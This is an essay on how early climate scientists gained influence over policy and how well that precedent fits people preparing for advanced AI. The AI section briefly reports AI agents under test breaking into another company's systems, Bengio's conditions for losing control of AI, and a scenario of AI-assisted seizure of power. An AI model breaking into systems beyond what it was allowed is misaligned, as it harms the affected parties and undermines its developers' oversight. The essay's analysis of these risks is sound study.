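David Hart and David Victor's 1993 paper, *Scientific Elites and the Making of US Policy for Climate Change Research, 1957–74*, covers an earlier period. The elites were senior scientists who also advised the government and ran institutions. Research on the carbon cycle and on models of the atmosphere developed largely separately, and these scientists helped connect both to subjects that officials already cared about. In the 1960s, many officials were interested in deliberately changing the weather. Around 1970 they became interested in pollution, and the scientists began to present climate change as another form of pollution.

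Carroll Wilson could not have built a climate model, but he helped bring climate research to diplomats. He taught management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had been the first general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In 1970 and 1971 he organised two large studies of how people were changing the global environment and climate, the second in Stockholm. Diplomats read the results as they prepared for the 1972 United Nations conference. Wilson knew how to raise money, whom to invite and when governments would want an answer.

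Reputation could outweigh expertise partly because officials had no good way to check the science. A White House aide could not tell whether a model handled clouds correctly, but he could find out who had run a laboratory, kept secrets and given sensible advice before. Physicists had earned this kind of trust through their work on nuclear weapons and defence. It helped Nierenberg when he advised patience in 1983, and again when he attributed warming to the sun in 1989, when the evidence for his position was much weaker.

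Hart and Victor's study is mainly about research policy, so it can only partly explain the fight over emissions. A government can please its scientists by giving them a research programme, but limits on coal and oil would have created powerful opponents. Frank Press had enough standing to get his 1977 memo to Carter, but he did not win over the energy secretary.

Senior advisers also often recommended calm. In *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020), the historian Gabriel Henderson traces this habit to the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration wanted Americans to take nuclear war seriously without becoming hysterical. Revelle took the same tone when he wrote about nuclear waste. In 1973 Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, put the phrase "between complacency and panic" in the title of an article on the environment. Four years later Press told Carter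 that climate policy should be "neither complacent nor panicky", and the Academy's spokesmen compared their advice to a yellow traffic light. In 1983 Nierenberg used the phrase "concern, but not panic".

Henderson thinks these advisers were protecting the credibility of science when many Americans had stopped trusting it, partly because of the Vietnam War. Their caution was also a way to wait until scientists knew more or someone found a better solution. A minority of scientists warned at the time that waiting too long would make the problem harder to solve. An adviser who always chooses the middle position will also be slow to notice when the evidence has changed.

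### Keeling and Ramanathan

Keeling mostly stayed with his measurements, although he signed the 1965 report to Lyndon Johnson and Woodwell's appeal in 1979. His influence came from his graph of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, which other people could use. Before he made those measurements, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that carbon dioxide was building up at all, but afterwards the argument was about what the increase would do. Measurements like Keeling's also gave Woodwell's colleagues their best reason to reject Woodwell's figures for deforestation.

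Someone else would eventually have measured the increase in carbon dioxide. Bert Bolin's institute was taking air samples from aircraft in the 1960s. But a record of slow change is more valuable the earlier it starts, and Keeling was unusually accurate and stubborn. He also needed people with more standing to protect him. Nierenberg supported him steadily through repeated difficulties with funding, and this may have done more for climate science than the 1983 report did.

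In 1975, Veerabhadran Ramanathan, an Indian-born atmospheric scientist at a NASA laboratory in Virginia, calculated that a molecule of the main chlorofluorocarbons could trap more than ten thousand times as much heat as an extra molecule of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs most of the infrared radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so adding more has a limited effect. Chlorofluorocarbons absorb wavelengths that otherwise pass easily through the air, so even a tiny amount matters.

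The finding took about ten years to affect policy discussions. In 1982 the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, listed Ramanathan as an invited expert on Smagorinsky's panel, whose members included Hansen and Syukuro Manabe. The panel said that other trace gases could have a substantial effect and that scientists should monitor them. The 1983 report included a section on these gases by Leonard Machta, which Ausubel believes was the first significant review of the subject. Ramanathan's 1985 paper with several colleagues then gave the scientists at Villach their main argument for urgency.

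Ramanathan's calculation showed how strongly these gases trap heat, but other scientists had to measure how fast they were accumulating before anyone could say how much warming they would cause. After that, Bolin and Mostafa Tolba had more influence than he did on what happened next. Governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons in 1987 mainly to protect the ozone layer, although the restrictions also slowed global warming.

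### Al Gore and Crispin Tickell

Gore took a course from Revelle at Harvard in the late 1960s. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, he recalled that Revelle had shown the class the first eight years of Keeling's measurements and explained what they might mean. Gore repeated this story many times, including in his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. By then he was a politician famous for his work on climate, which may have led him to remember the course as a clearer beginning than it was.

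His later actions are better documented. Gore entered the House of Representatives in 1977, and in July 1981 he helped hold a hearing on carbon dioxide at which Revelle testified. According to a transcript from the House Science and Technology Committee, his investigations subcommittee also took part in the 1982 hearing on the Department of Energy's carbon dioxide programme, at which Hansen testified. Gore was already working on climate six years before the drought of 1988, and his choice of Revelle as a witness fits the story about Harvard.

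But other politicians took up the subject without having been Revelle's students. James Scheuer, a congressman from New York, held the 1982 hearing jointly with Gore. Ribicoff became interested after hearing a warning about carbon dioxide from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and reading an article by Gordon MacDonald in the *Washington Post*. If Gore had never taken Revelle's course, Congress would probably still have held hearings in the early 1980s. But it might not have had a senator in 1989 who knew the subject well enough to turn the White House's changes to Hansen's testimony into front-page news.

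Gore was also more convinced of the need for action than his teacher, Revelle, had been in 1982, when Revelle was telling colleagues that some effects on farming might be good. Gore's stronger conviction cannot have come from knowing more than Revelle. Even as vice president, Gore could not get strong limits on American emissions. Before he went to Japan in 1997 to help negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate had made clear that it would reject the treaty.

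Tickell, a British diplomat, learned about climate later in life, during a year at Harvard in the mid-1970s. In 1977 he published *Climatic Change and World Affairs*, in which he argued that governments would need to deal with climate change together. He stayed in diplomacy and became Britain's ambassador to the United Nations in 1987.

On 27 September 1988 Margaret Thatcher told the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". Revelle had used almost the same image three decades earlier. She also discussed acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. She wrote in her memoirs that no television crews came, and that because she had been counting on their lights to read her text, someone had to pass candelabra along the table.

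Tickell later recalled encouraging Thatcher to make the speech, and most accounts give him some of the credit. His book and his access to her make this believable. But in her memoirs Thatcher says she spent two weekends on the draft with George Guise, her adviser on science. She had also trained as a chemist, and the ozone hole and the American drought had already been in the news. Tickell probably affected when she spoke and how seriously she took the subject, but the evidence does not show that she would have ignored it without him.

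The speech mattered more than its first audience suggested, because a conservative leader had treated climate change as a serious problem. In 1990 Thatcher opened the new Hadley Centre for climate research at the Met Office, which John Houghton led at the time. But in her 2002 book *Statecraft* she attacked what she saw as alarmism about global warming and warned against expensive measures to prevent it.

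## How much of the influence came from prior expertise, and how much from later events?

The early climate scientists' influence often depended on both their prior expertise and an event that made other people listen, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage to each. Events did more to determine when governments and the public paid attention, while expertise did more to determine what the scientists could tell them.

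A more useful question is about counterfactual influence, meaning how different the outcome would have been without a given person or event. The answer depends heavily on whether somebody else would have done the same job.

### Why percentages mislead

Suppose Congress passes a law only if a drought occurs and an expert is ready to explain it.

| | Drought | No drought |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ready | Law passes | No law |
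| No expert ready | No law | No law |

The law would not have passed without both the drought and the expert, so the credit can't be divided between them as shares of one whole. Removing either would have meant no law, so each seems to deserve 100 percent of the credit, which adds up to 200 percent.

The total can also be zero. If two experts are each ready and able to do the job, removing either one changes nothing, so neither has any counterfactual influence, even though the law could not have passed without an expert.

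Replacements are rarely that certain, so it helps to use probabilities. Let *e* be the chance that the event occurs, *p* the chance that the expert is in place, and *r* the chance that a replacement does as well if she is not. The chance of the law passing is then

*e* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*].

In an invented example, there is a 40 percent chance of a drought, a 50 percent chance that the expert is in place, and a 75 percent chance that a replacement would do as well. The law then has a 35 percent chance of passing. That chance rises to 40 percent if the expert is certain to be in place and falls to 30 percent if she is certain to be absent, so her presence adds 10 percentage points. It would add 40 if nobody could replace her.

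Her influence also looks larger in hindsight. Once the drought has happened, her presence raises the chance of a law by 25 points, from 75 to 100 percent. When she chose her career, she could therefore have expected less influence than a historian who studies only drought years will see.

On the other hand, an expert may have more than one chance at a drought. If she stays ready through three periods, each with an independent 40 percent chance of drought, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Her presence then adds about 20 percentage points instead of 10. James Hansen was lucky that the summer of 1988 was so hot and dry, but he had been testifying since 1982, and several other hot summers could have given him a similar opening.

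### Four comparisons

Nobody can observe how the 1980s would have gone without a drought or without Hansen. Four comparisons from the period come closest to showing this, but in each of them something else changed too.

- Hansen gave the same Senate committee much of the same evidence in November 1987 and June 1988, and only his second appearance made headlines. By June there was a drought, but he had also finished his simulations and chosen blunter words, and Senator Timothy Wirth had alerted the press.
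- Hansen and Syukuro Manabe testified at the same hearing in the same heat, and Hansen got far more attention. They made different claims, and Wirth had put Hansen first.
- Experts who met at Villach in 1980 and 1985 expected about the same warming from doubled carbon dioxide, but only the 1985 group asked governments to use the findings in policy. The 1985 group also had a different membership, stronger evidence about trace gases, sponsors who wanted advice and the example of the ozone convention.
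- WMO asked for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, a year before the hot summer of 1988. The heat therefore did not cause that decision, but earlier events, such as the ozone negotiations, may have contributed to it.

In his memoirs, Hansen attributes the success of his 1988 testimony to coincidence, writing that "nature, science and politics aligned" on the day of the hearing. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, gives more weight to Hansen's words. He compared Hansen's testimony in 1986, 1987 and 1988 and argues that Hansen gradually learned to speak to non-scientists. Researchers usually qualify their claims with words such as "may" and "could" when writing for one another, but accounts for the public tend to leave these out, which makes the findings sound more certain.

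Besel accepts that the weather helped, but Hansen's wording and the weather changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Doing so would require a blunt witness in ordinary weather and a more cautious one during the drought. Wallace Broecker, who warned senators of harsh changes in January 1987, roughly fits the first description, and Manabe roughly fits the second. Neither man's testimony turned climate change into a major national issue, while Hansen's blunt testimony during the drought did. This suggests that the attention required both blunt testimony and a drought, though comparing three men who presented different evidence is a weak substitute for an experiment.

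Besel cites polls in which the share of respondents who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 38 percent in 1981 to 79 percent in 1989. But the polls were eight years apart, and in that time scientists discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Franz reports that international media coverage of climate change began rising steeply in 1987–88 and peaked in 1990. Some of the increase in awareness would probably have happened without either the drought or Hansen.

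### Kingdon's policy windows

Political scientists have two well-known theories that could explain these cases. The first comes from John Kingdon, who studied why governments suddenly take up some issues after years of neglect. He described three mostly separate "streams": officials notice some problems and overlook others; specialists work on solutions, often long before anyone asks for them; and elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do.

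A policy window opens when the three come together. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Politicians often turn to another problem before specialists can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist already.

Kingdon called the people who promote these solutions policy entrepreneurs. *Policy entrepreneurship in climate governance* (Green, 2020) quotes a definition that distinguishes them by their willingness to invest resources such as "time, energy, reputation". Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues, who drew up a five-year plan for a climate treaty in 1985, are a good example.

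If Kingdon is right, three things should be true of the early climate scientists:

- Their influence should have come in bursts.
- The timing of those bursts should have depended more on events than on new findings.
- Well-prepared people should have achieved little when no window was open.

American attention to climate in 1988 fits all three, as does the Toronto conference. Franz points out that when the conference's planners decided to use the results of the 1987 workshops, nobody could have foreseen how much publicity it would get. When reporters arrived during a heat wave, the scientists already had a method for turning a limit on warming into a limit on emissions.

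Events outside science also mattered in earlier research policy. Hart and Victor found that senior scientists involved in American climate research between 1957 and the early 1970s changed their political strategies mainly in response to such events rather than to scientific discoveries.

The IPCC also fits this pattern, although the opportunity arose inside the American government, out of public view. The agencies had to agree on an answer to Mostafa Tolba's letter, and Bo Döös had a suitable design to offer.

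Even insiders found it hard to tell when an opportunity to influence policy was near. In 1987 the climate scientist William Kellogg wrote that he had yet to see an important government or industrial decision that took climate change into account, and he gave several reasons to doubt that nations would unite to prevent it. His pessimism was reasonable, since very little had happened in the previous thirty years. But that same year, WMO asked for the assessment that became the IPCC.

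A serious weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it fits almost anything. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, notes that its flexible concepts can apply in most contexts, and complains that most scholars use them superficially. Someone who already knows that a policy changed can nearly always find a window that opened just before. The theory is also hard to apply when policy didn't change. For example, the conflicting Academy and EPA reports of October 1983 drew press coverage but led to no limits on emissions. A window could have opened and then closed, or never opened at all, and the theory gives no clear way to decide.

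Public attention is also only a first step toward policy. A report from the National Academies Press lists ambitious politicians and the weather among the reasons for the attention in 1988, but distinguishes getting an issue on the agenda from keeping it there. Wirth's bill to cut emissions by 20 percent failed despite a prepared sponsor, a drought and plenty of publicity.

### Haas's epistemic communities

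Peter Haas, another American political scientist, gives experts a larger part. He studied epistemic communities, networks of professionals whom governments recognise as authorities on a subject. According to Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the idea, the members of such a network share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
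- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project.

These experts gain influence when officials do not understand a problem well enough to know their country's interests. Officials may not realise this until a crisis or shock. The experts then explain the problem, suggest policies and take jobs in government agencies and international organisations, where their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas therefore expects experts to have more influence when they agree with one another, and countries that listen to them to behave differently from those that do not.

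The years after the 1985 Villach conference fit this quite well. Gordon Goodman put the conference's conclusions into the Brundtland report, and Bert Bolin became chairman of the IPCC. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (Hughes, 2024) quotes Matthew Paterson, who saw the IPCC as "the epistemic community at its most organised".

West Germany provides another case. The climatologist Egon Degens attended the Villach conference and then joined discussions with the German Physical Society. In November 1985 the society published a warning of a "climate catastrophe", and in January 1986 it presented the warning to the press. Newspapers and broadcasters illustrated it with images of cracked earth and the North Sea flooding Cologne Cathedral. According to Franz, who draws on research by Jill Jäger and colleagues, the warning drove German climate policy, and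 a parliamentary commission published its first interim report in 1988.

German politicians took up climate change about two years before the American drought. This fits Haas's claim that information from experts can itself create the shock that makes officials pay attention. The German case does not show that American scientists could have done the same. American experts had disagreed in public in 1983, and Haas notes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the question.

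Haas's theory works less well for the years before 1985. Climate scientists already held similar beliefs about the cause of warming in 1980, but they had no common policy project. George Woodwell wanted early changes in the use of fossil fuels, while most of William Nierenberg's committee preferred more research. They were not yet an epistemic community by Haas's own definition. His theory can help explain what the scientists achieved after they agreed to call for policy, but not why they came to agree. The ozone convention, an event outside climate science, seems to have mattered a good deal in bringing about that agreement.

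The theory also assumes that officials know they are uncertain, but John Sununu, George Bush's chief of staff, thought he understood the problem. Hansen recalls that Sununu believed the oceans could absorb so much heat that warming would be negligible. Warren Washington, who led the modelling group at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, explained to him that only the upper layers of the ocean matter over short periods. Sununu still wanted a climate model for his desktop computer. The centre eventually gave him a simple one in which he could choose how much heat went into the ocean. Hansen, who is not a neutral witness, says there is no evidence that Sununu used it for any serious study.

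Haas doubted that climate change was a good case for his theory. Hughes lists his reasons, which include American resistance, the high cost of action and how unevenly that cost would fall on different countries. Haas also thought governments had designed the IPCC to control the scientists. Governments elect its chairman, for instance, so they can reject someone who might be too effective.

Later research supports some of this. *The global politics of scientific consensus* uses records of IPCC negotiations to show that governments try to influence the panel's account of the science to suit their bargaining positions. The main division is between countries that industrialised early and those that industrialised recently. Large polluters are more likely to agree with one another about relatively uncertain findings. So uncertainty may lead some officials to consult experts, but it also gives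 governments more room to favour the interpretation that suits them.

Hughes also describes an alternative to Haas's theory from Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone negotiations. Litfin argued that once scientists have produced a finding, anyone can use it, and much of the power goes to "knowledge brokers", who interpret the finding for policymakers. Litfin's account fits Al Gore and Crispin Tickell better, because neither belonged to a community of climate researchers.

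The two main theories are compatible, and *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) discusses how epistemic communities might fit into Kingdon's streams. Kingdon's theory better explains the timing of American attention, while Haas's better explains the content of the Brundtland report and the IPCC's first assessment. Neither gives much reason to expect strict limits on emissions, which would have required powerful governments to accept large costs.

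### What happened to everyone else?

Bolin and Hansen are well known because they succeeded. Other people prepared for years and changed little, and a history that leaves them out will make preparation look more rewarding than it was. In *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, Hart examined how early climate researchers tried to win support between 1957 and 1974 and concluded that none of their strategies was particularly successful.

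One way to correct for this is to take a complete list from a given date and count how many of the people on it later had a particular kind of influence. Three lists are available: the panel that Jule Charney led in 1979, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) of 1986 and the witnesses at Hansen's hearing in June 1988. For the AGGG, the table follows Hughes, who counts seven members, while Agrawala named six.

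In the table, "led" means chairing the IPCC or one of its three original working groups, or chairing the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention. "Steered" means organising the 1987 workshops at Villach and Bellagio or sitting on their steering committee.

| List | People | Led | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 9 | 1 (Bolin) | 1 (Bolin) |
| AGGG, 1986 | 7 | 1 (Bolin) | 3 (Bolin, Goodman, Hare) |
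| Witnesses, June 1988 | 6 | 0 | 2 (Oppenheimer, Woodwell) |

Bolin and Manabe each appear on two lists, so the 22 places belong to 20 people. Only one of the 20, Bolin, led the IPCC, a working group or the negotiations. Five, including Bolin, helped to steer the workshops. Hansen did neither, but his testimony clearly had a large effect on American attention to climate change. So six of the 20 had at least one of these kinds of influence.

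The other 14 still contributed, because the IPCC needed existing research to assess. But most of these people, though among the best-informed in the world, did not go on to run the process that followed.

Of the five men who held the leading posts (Bolin, John Houghton, Yuri Izrael, Fred Bernthal and Jean Ripert), only Bolin appears on any of the three lists. Two of the others ran national weather services and two worked in foreign affairs. For most of these posts, a senior government position was a better route than a place on an early climate panel.

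These counts have several limits:

- The lists are short, so one different appointment would change the results a lot.
- The sponsors of the AGGG chose people who were already prominent, and the 1988 witnesses had already gained the attention of Congress. Only the Charney panel dates from well before climate became a political issue.
- The two roles are narrow. They leave out private advice, posts in national governments and anything that people did after 1992.
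- There is no comparison group. To find out whether early work on climate raised someone's chances, one would also need to follow equally senior scientists who entered the field later or never entered it.

The one-in-nine figure for Charney's panel is therefore useful mostly as a reason not to treat Bolin's career as typical, and it is not an estimate of anyone's odds.

### Would someone else have done the job?

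The chairmanship of the IPCC is the role that someone else could most plausibly have filled. Houghton, James Bruce and Kenneth Hare all had scientific training and experience of international committees, so one of them could probably have chaired the panel if Bolin had refused. It is less certain that he would have done it as well. Houghton, for example, ran the British weather service, and some governments might have trusted him less than a professor from Sweden. Agrawala's worry about a less respected chairman hardly applies, since none of the three was obscure.

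Mostafa Tolba is harder to judge, because he started the process. Agrawala asked whether governments could have set up an intergovernmental panel sooner, and he thinks the first realistic opportunity came just after the Villach conference in October 1985. WMO had appointed expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975, but the evidence was still too sketchy then to interest policymakers. WMO asked for the assessment twenty months after Villach, so even a perfectly prepared person could have saved less than two years.

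Without Tolba, the delay could have been longer, since someone else would have had to get the American agencies to argue about a treaty. Some accounts give him a smaller role. John Zillman, whose histories Hughes cites, traced the panel to debate and corridor conversations at WMO's 1987 Congress. If Zillman is right, several people were already looking for something similar, and Tolba was easier to replace than Agrawala suggests.

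Hansen would have been difficult to replace in June 1988, when he testified that greenhouse warming was under way. Manabe did not make the same claim, Stephen Schneider hesitated to, and Broecker was willing to be blunt but had not spent a decade building a record of global temperature. Hansen was more replaceable over a longer period, because the Earth kept warming and the IPCC reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Without him, Americans might have paid less attention to climate change in 1988 and more a few years later.

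Goodman's influence depended on a single connection, to the Brundtland commission. Jäger and William Clark could also have drafted the climate passages of its report, but Goodman was the one the commission had asked for advice.

Seniority seems to have mattered more than an early start for getting posts. Houghton and Izrael qualified through the offices they held, and Robert Watson through his work on ozone. Starting early mattered more for gathering evidence, because a scientist who took up the subject in 1985, even one as talented as Charles David Keeling, could not have measured the air of the 1960s.

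Bolin had both early expertise and seniority, and their effects are hard to separate. Without his work on the carbon cycle, he might still have been senior enough to lead the IPCC, much as Houghton was senior enough to lead one of its working groups. But he would have had less authority with climate scientists and probably would not have edited the study behind the Villach conference. Early entry can also lead to seniority, because in a field of a few dozen people, someone who arrives early and stays may be chairing its committees within ten years.

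These judgements all consider removing one person while everyone else stays in place. Removing the whole field would have made a much greater difference. Allan, in an annotated bibliography on climate governance, argues that the history of the climate regime must begin with the basic science of the 1960s and 1970s. The 1930s are a rough test of this. The United States had severe heat and drought, and Guy Callendar was already arguing that warming had begun. But there were no general circulation models, no reliable measurements of rising carbon dioxide and hardly any other scientists who took him seriously, and governments did not take up the issue for another fifty years.

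## How well does the precedent fit people preparing for advanced AI?

The early climate scientists are a better precedent for people gaining organising experience and standing than for people becoming experts on AI. Estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth stayed much the same for decades, so scientists could still use what they had learned when governments began to listen. AI systems change within months, so knowledge of them may go out of date much sooner. Many of the people who understand these systems best also work for the companies that governments may want to restrict. And AI is starting to do some of the experts' work.

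### Why prepare before an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI that speeds up the research further. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that within two decades, and perhaps much sooner, AI will probably be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires.

Progress might slow soon after AI researchers begin improving their successors. This would happen if, for example, the first generation doubled the performance of the next, but that generation could improve performance only by half. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles performance, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this acceleration at roughly even.

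They expect very fast technological change even without such a loop. They estimate that the world would get a century's worth of new technology in ten years if total research effort grew about 600-fold in that time, or nearly doubled every year. Human research effort grows by only about 4 percent a year. But in their cautious scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold every year once it has caught up with the human total. At that rate, it would grow about ten-million-fold in ten years, which leaves plenty of room for delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment.

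Governments would not speed up to match faster technological progress. They signed the climate convention in June 1992, almost seven years after the Villach conference of October 1985. If technology advanced at ten times its usual speed, nearly seventy years' worth of new technology would arrive during a negotiation of the same length.

An obvious reply is that people should wait and let advanced AI solve the problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand will make a difference only until AI can do it far faster, after which the early efforts will be "swamped". But they think other preparation cannot wait:

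- Some dangers may come before AI can deal with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and more advanced AI would then work for that group.
- Treaties and institutions take years to set up, and officials need time to learn about a new subject.
- Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may take office well before it starts.
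- Rival countries might agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

Only the time it takes to learn the subject is a direct reason to become an expert early. The other points are reasons for governments and companies to make certain decisions early, though they would want advice from people who already understood the subject.

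### The argument from precedent

Someone could cite the early climate scientists as evidence that this kind of preparation works. The argument needs four premises:

1. The main decisions about AI will reach governments later, as decisions about climate did in the late 1980s.
2. What people learn about AI now will still apply when that happens.
3. The people who learned it will be in a position to use it.
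4. They will do better than whoever would have taken their place.

Bert Bolin's career fits the first three criteria well, but the fourth is less certain even for him, since someone else could probably have chaired the IPCC. Most of his colleagues on the early climate panels don't meet the third criterion.

### AI is already political

Roger Revelle told a congressional committee about the greenhouse effect in 1957, some thirty years before governments took up the issue. People who start preparing for advanced AI now will not have a quiet period like that. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointment, and its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate, according to the UN's account.

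Public attention rose sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. His post got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the heads of AI companies drew still more attention to the subject by calling for a slowdown.

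Coxon resigned after an alarming event that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The resignation looks a lot like James Hansen's blunt statement during a drought in the summer of 1988. In both cases, it is hard to tell how much of the attention was due to the event and how much to the person.

Officials have also taken up the idea of an intelligence explosion. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it "remarkable" how few important decision-makers had recognized the possibility. In October 2026, according to the European Commission, the European Union's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting about losing control of AI models and about AI that improves itself.

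Someone who takes up AI policy now is more like a person who took up climate policy in 1988 than like Bolin in 1959. A person starting in 1988 could still have influenced policy, because governments had not yet negotiated the climate convention or the Kyoto Protocol, but other people already held most of the senior positions in the field.

The first premise still holds for some narrower questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections AI systems should have if they turn out to have interests of their own. Both also expect disputes over who may claim resources in space. A few people could become leading experts on these questions quite quickly, much as Bolin and Charles David Keeling did on carbon dioxide. But governments may never ask for their advice, or may ask only after AI can give better advice than they can.

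### Arrhenius and the limits of early knowledge

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published a review of how well people had planned for events decades away. MIRI wanted to know whether anything people did about AI then would predictably help later. One of the cases it reviewed was Svante Arrhenius's 1896 work on carbon dioxide.

Jonah Sinick, who did the research, concluded that Arrhenius had modelled the climate surprisingly well with the little information he had. Scientists still use his equation, in which each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming. But Arrhenius greatly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do more good than harm. According to the review, people would probably have made things worse if they had believed him and burned more coal to help humanity.

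Arrhenius understood the physics but would still have given bad advice, because he misjudged future fuel use. Wrong predictions of fuel use also contributed to the errors in Bolin's later forecasts. Their understanding of the climate held up much better than their predictions of what people would do.

Otherwise, MIRI's review drew no confident conclusions from the few cases it covered. It listed "early efforts to mitigate global warming" among cases that might be worth studying, but had not examined them. Its most encouraging story came from the economist Lant Pritchett, who gave much of the credit for India's recovery from its 1991 economic crisis to people influenced by a think tank that the Ford Foundation had set up ten years earlier. The think tank had seemed to achieve nothing until the crisis. Sinick could not find anyone to confirm the story.

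### How quickly does knowledge of AI go out of date?

Jule Charney's 1979 range for climate sensitivity lasted for decades partly because the climate remained the same kind of system while scientists studied it.

A few trends in AI have been fairly steady too. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power used to train the most advanced models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2010. Like Keeling's graph of carbon dioxide, that trend stayed useful: a person who learned about it in 2015 could still have used it ten years later. But people can't use it to predict what a new model will be able to do. In 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on a test of very hard science questions. About eighteen months later, the best models beat experts with doctorates, so an official still relying on a 2023 briefing would have been badly misled.

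General ideas about AI have lasted longer. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, says researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. He thinks all three were present in the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who had learned about these conditions years earlier would have understood the incident faster than a newcomer, even without having worked on the models involved.

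However, Arrhenius's example shows that people can know what causes a danger without knowing which policy will reduce it. Bolin's organising experience carried over from weather and acid rain to the IPCC. For people preparing for AI, similar organising experience will probably stay useful for longer than detailed knowledge of today's models.

### Experts who work for the companies

Most early climate scientists worked for governments or universities, and few worked for coal or oil companies. By contrast, many leading AI experts work for companies that build AI, and these companies know things about their newest models that outsiders do not.

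This makes the experts harder to trust. People can suspect company staff of protecting profits when they play down a danger, and of advertising how powerful their products are when they warn of one. Newton calls AI companies "flawed messengers" for reasons like these, and adds that critics can accuse the companies of shifting blame or seeking rules that favour them. He thinks this helps explain why most people had dismissed the risk of extinction as a fantasy.

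Government scientists were not fully independent either. The White House edited Hansen's 1989 testimony, but he exposed the changes and kept his job at NASA. Coxon gave up his job to make his warning, which probably made it more convincing, but he lost his access to the company. An AI researcher may therefore have to choose between keeping access and gaining the public's trust, a choice Hansen mostly avoided.

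AI researchers have one source of influence that climate scientists lacked, because AI companies need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. They would have to do so soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their research.

Climate scientists who joined the field early and stayed could become senior in it. But an AI researcher who spends ten years becoming senior might find that the companies no longer need human researchers. So the researchers who currently have the most bargaining power have a reason to use it soon, even if they would be better prepared later.

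### Could AI replace the experts?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how much AI is contributing to building its own successors.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise.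 Claude was not fully autonomous in any category, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

These tasks are not policy advice, but an adviser also spends much of the day reading research, checking calculations and writing summaries. If an official can get an answer from AI that is as good as an expert's, the expert's knowledge matters less. That is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because an AI that thousands of officials can use at once could replace the expert.

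But officials may not take good advice even when it is available. By Hansen's account, John Sununu seems never to have made serious use of his desktop climate model. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials choose human advisers partly for loyalty and personal acquaintance. In 2025, American and British civil servants who handled sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people who remain in charge will rely on their own knowledge and beliefs, which may not change fast enough during an intelligence explosion.

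An official deciding whether to restrict AI would also have good reason to want a second opinion from a person. An adviser's standing with officials may therefore stay valuable longer than their subject expertise. An adviser whom a minister already trusts could use AI to find the answer and then persuade the minister to act on it.

### What writers on AI have taken from climate

Writers who compare AI with climate change often look for lessons about policy and institutions. *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, by legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025), draws lessons from climate policy for AI that could match people at most tasks. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said oversight of AI could start with a body like the IPCC, according to a Guardian report in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

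Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* presents how much people achieved on climate "step by step" as encouraging. Its history runs from the World Climate Conference of 1979 to the Paris Agreement of 2015, a span of 36 years. The precedent is encouraging for people preparing for advanced AI only if they also have time for many small steps.

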